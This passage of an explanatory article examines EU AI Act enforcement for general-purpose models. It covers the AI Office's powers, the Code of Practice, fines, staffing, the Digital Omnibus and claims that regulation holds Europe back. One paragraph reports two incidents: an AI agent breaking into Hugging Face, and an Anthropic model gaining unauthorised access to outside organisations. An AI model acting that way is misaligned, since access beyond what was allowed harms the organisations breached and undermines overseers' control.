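The authority Gorzala had in mind became the AI Office, which the Commission set up in February 2024. In July 2025, weeks before the duties of generative model providers began, the Commission published its guidelines for them and a group of experts finished the Code of Practice. Companies in high-risk areas, such as those that sell software for screening job applicants, have waited longer for guidance. The Commission's press release of 30 July 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency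 requirements*, still lists as a draft the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

### Three dates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025). GPT-4 therefore has until 2027, while GPT-5, which came out just after the duties began, had to comply at once.

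In the year before enforcement, the AI Office collected information from providers of the most advanced models and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the supervision very cooperative. The largest providers still did not publish their training-content summaries promptly.

### The Code of Practice

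For example, the Act requires some providers to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify how, so the Code sets out the steps. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Drafting began in September 2024. In each round, the experts published a draft, participants commented on it in writing and in meetings, and the experts revised it. When the second draft came out on 19 December 2024, the European Commission planned to open a survey at the same time and hold working-group meetings in the week of 13 January. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes the process from a participant's side. The organisation joined plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final text.

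Gorzala may have taken part in the same way through her AI Office working groups, but no source shows what she did in them.

The Code has three chapters, on transparency (which covers the documentation duties), copyright, and safety and security. All providers of general-purpose models can use the first two, but the third is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" them, according to the compliance software company Dastra. Providers that don't rely on the Code must show that they comply in another suitable way, which the Commission assesses separately.

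Signatories can still face enforcement. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, states in its preamble (published on EUR-Lex) that the codes do not grant a "presumption of conformity", so the AI Office need not assume that a company complies just because it has signed.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies must still comply with the AI Act, so X needs a copyright policy even though it rejected the copyright chapter.

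Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thought providers had no excuse for ignoring the Code. He said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that they had "obtained important concessions" and that the credibility of the EU's rules now depended on the AI Office.

In her interview, Gorzala predicted "additional execution acts", by which she probably meant implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law. The AI Act originally allowed the Commission to approve the Code through such an act and so give it general validity across the EU. However, the Digital Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that the Code has limited legal effect and does not need such approval.

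### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can now request information and documents from a provider, as well as access to a model to test it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that it can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. If the AI Office finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. A recall would achieve little once other people have downloaded the parameters.

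The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The European Commission still regards dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. It has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which could help many of the companies Gorzala represented. A start-up that cannot get the documentation it needs from a model provider can now report that provider to the AI Office.

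### Enforcement since August 2026

The requests for information of 24 August 2026 were the AI Office's first formal step. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

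Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that there were more than 30 recipients and gives the date as 1 September. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate because he works with the providers, but the AI Office may have sent the requests in batches.

By then, two incidents had made enforcement more urgent. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he mentioned recalls as a possibility in extreme cases.

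In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were new or part of the August round.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission can answer that the duty to manage systemic risks starts with the large pre-training run. This argument works if the company later sells the model in the EU, but it is much less convincing for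 a model that never leaves the laboratory, because the Act's definition excludes pure research models.

By early December 2026, the AI Office had not publicly announced any fine, restriction or recall under these rules. It has few staff to prepare such measures. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. The safety team has, at best, about one person per model for the 33 models on Epoch AI's list alone.

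The Commission has proposed another 38 employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and the national authorities.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, wants the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like.

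Sending questions within three weeks was a reasonably quick start, but Touzet's six months end in early February 2027. The Commission also has a political reason to be careful, since most leading providers are American. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" US firms, Soares reports.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

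Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported mainly on the Omnibus proposal to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The final law postpones those rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

The Commission already had sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose AI models. The Omnibus widens the AI Office's responsibility for the systems built on them. The Office is now the only supervisor of a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and its underlying model. Exceptions cover critical infrastructure, financial institutions and law enforcement, among others. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It therefore oversees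 both GPT and ChatGPT, while an insurer that builds its own chatbot on GPT normally deals with a national authority.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU and seal its records. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain decisions. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

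The new law also requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no money. Until the budget funds more staff, the same small office must supervise more companies' products.

### Does regulation hold Europe back?

Gorzala argues that "regulation is not the obstacle" because Europe already lagged behind before the Act existed. That timing does rule out the Act as the cause of the earlier lag. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so even the prospect of regulation can hardly have deterred anyone from building one before ChatGPT appeared. But her argument does not cover older EU laws, such as those on data protection. It also cannot show what the AI Act has cost companies since, because no provider had any duties under it when she spoke.

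There were calls for a pause before the duties began, but in July 2025 the Commission ruled out a "stop the clock" on the Act, the law firm King & Spalding reported. After the Commission had proposed a delay for high-risk systems, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) that a postponement alone would not make European industry competitive and that lawmakers should use the extra time for structural reform. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the eventual changes "more cosmetic than real".

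These objections show discontent but do not measure costs, and DIGITALEUROPE represents its members' interests. The objections also mainly concern high-risk systems, such as AI in machinery and medical technology. A manufacturer's difficulties with those rules are weak evidence of whether the duties for general-purpose models stop European companies from developing such models.

The EU's own reasons for the delay are stronger evidence. In the preamble to the Omnibus, lawmakers accept that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities risked a "significant increase in implementation costs". This supports Gorzala's concern about implementation, but it weakens her flat statement that regulation is not the obstacle, because the Act can hold companies back if the EU implements it badly.

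She also argued that the Act helps innovation, partly through regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Member states originally had until August 2026 to set one up. The Omnibus extends the deadline to 2 August 2027 and allows the AI Office to set up another sandbox at EU level, with priority access for smaller companies.

Her view has some support from Mistral, which trained its two models above the compute threshold while the EU was negotiating and introducing the Act. One company is not conclusive evidence, but the rules did not keep Mistral out of the field. Gorzala's own remedies were more support for start-ups and easier immigration for skilled workers, neither of which requires weaker duties for model providers.

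Gorzala's expectation that other countries would follow Europe has proved less accurate. She cited the AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from 2022, as a sign that they already were, but the US government now opposes international AI regulation. According to the New York Times article summarised by Uuk, the Commission has yet to decide whether to tighten its own rules, partly because of the economic cost if other countries do not follow.

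Gorzala expected common rules within the EU to bring "significant relief for developers and businesses". The Act comes close to providing common rules for general-purpose models. A provider has one set of duties and one supervisor for the whole EU, although national copyright laws still differ.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a harder time. OpenAI can deal with the AI Office about both GPT and ChatGPT, but a European start-up that sells a product based on GPT usually comes under national supervision. Many of the companies Gorzala represented are probably in the start-up's position. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list still had only eight of the 27 contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).
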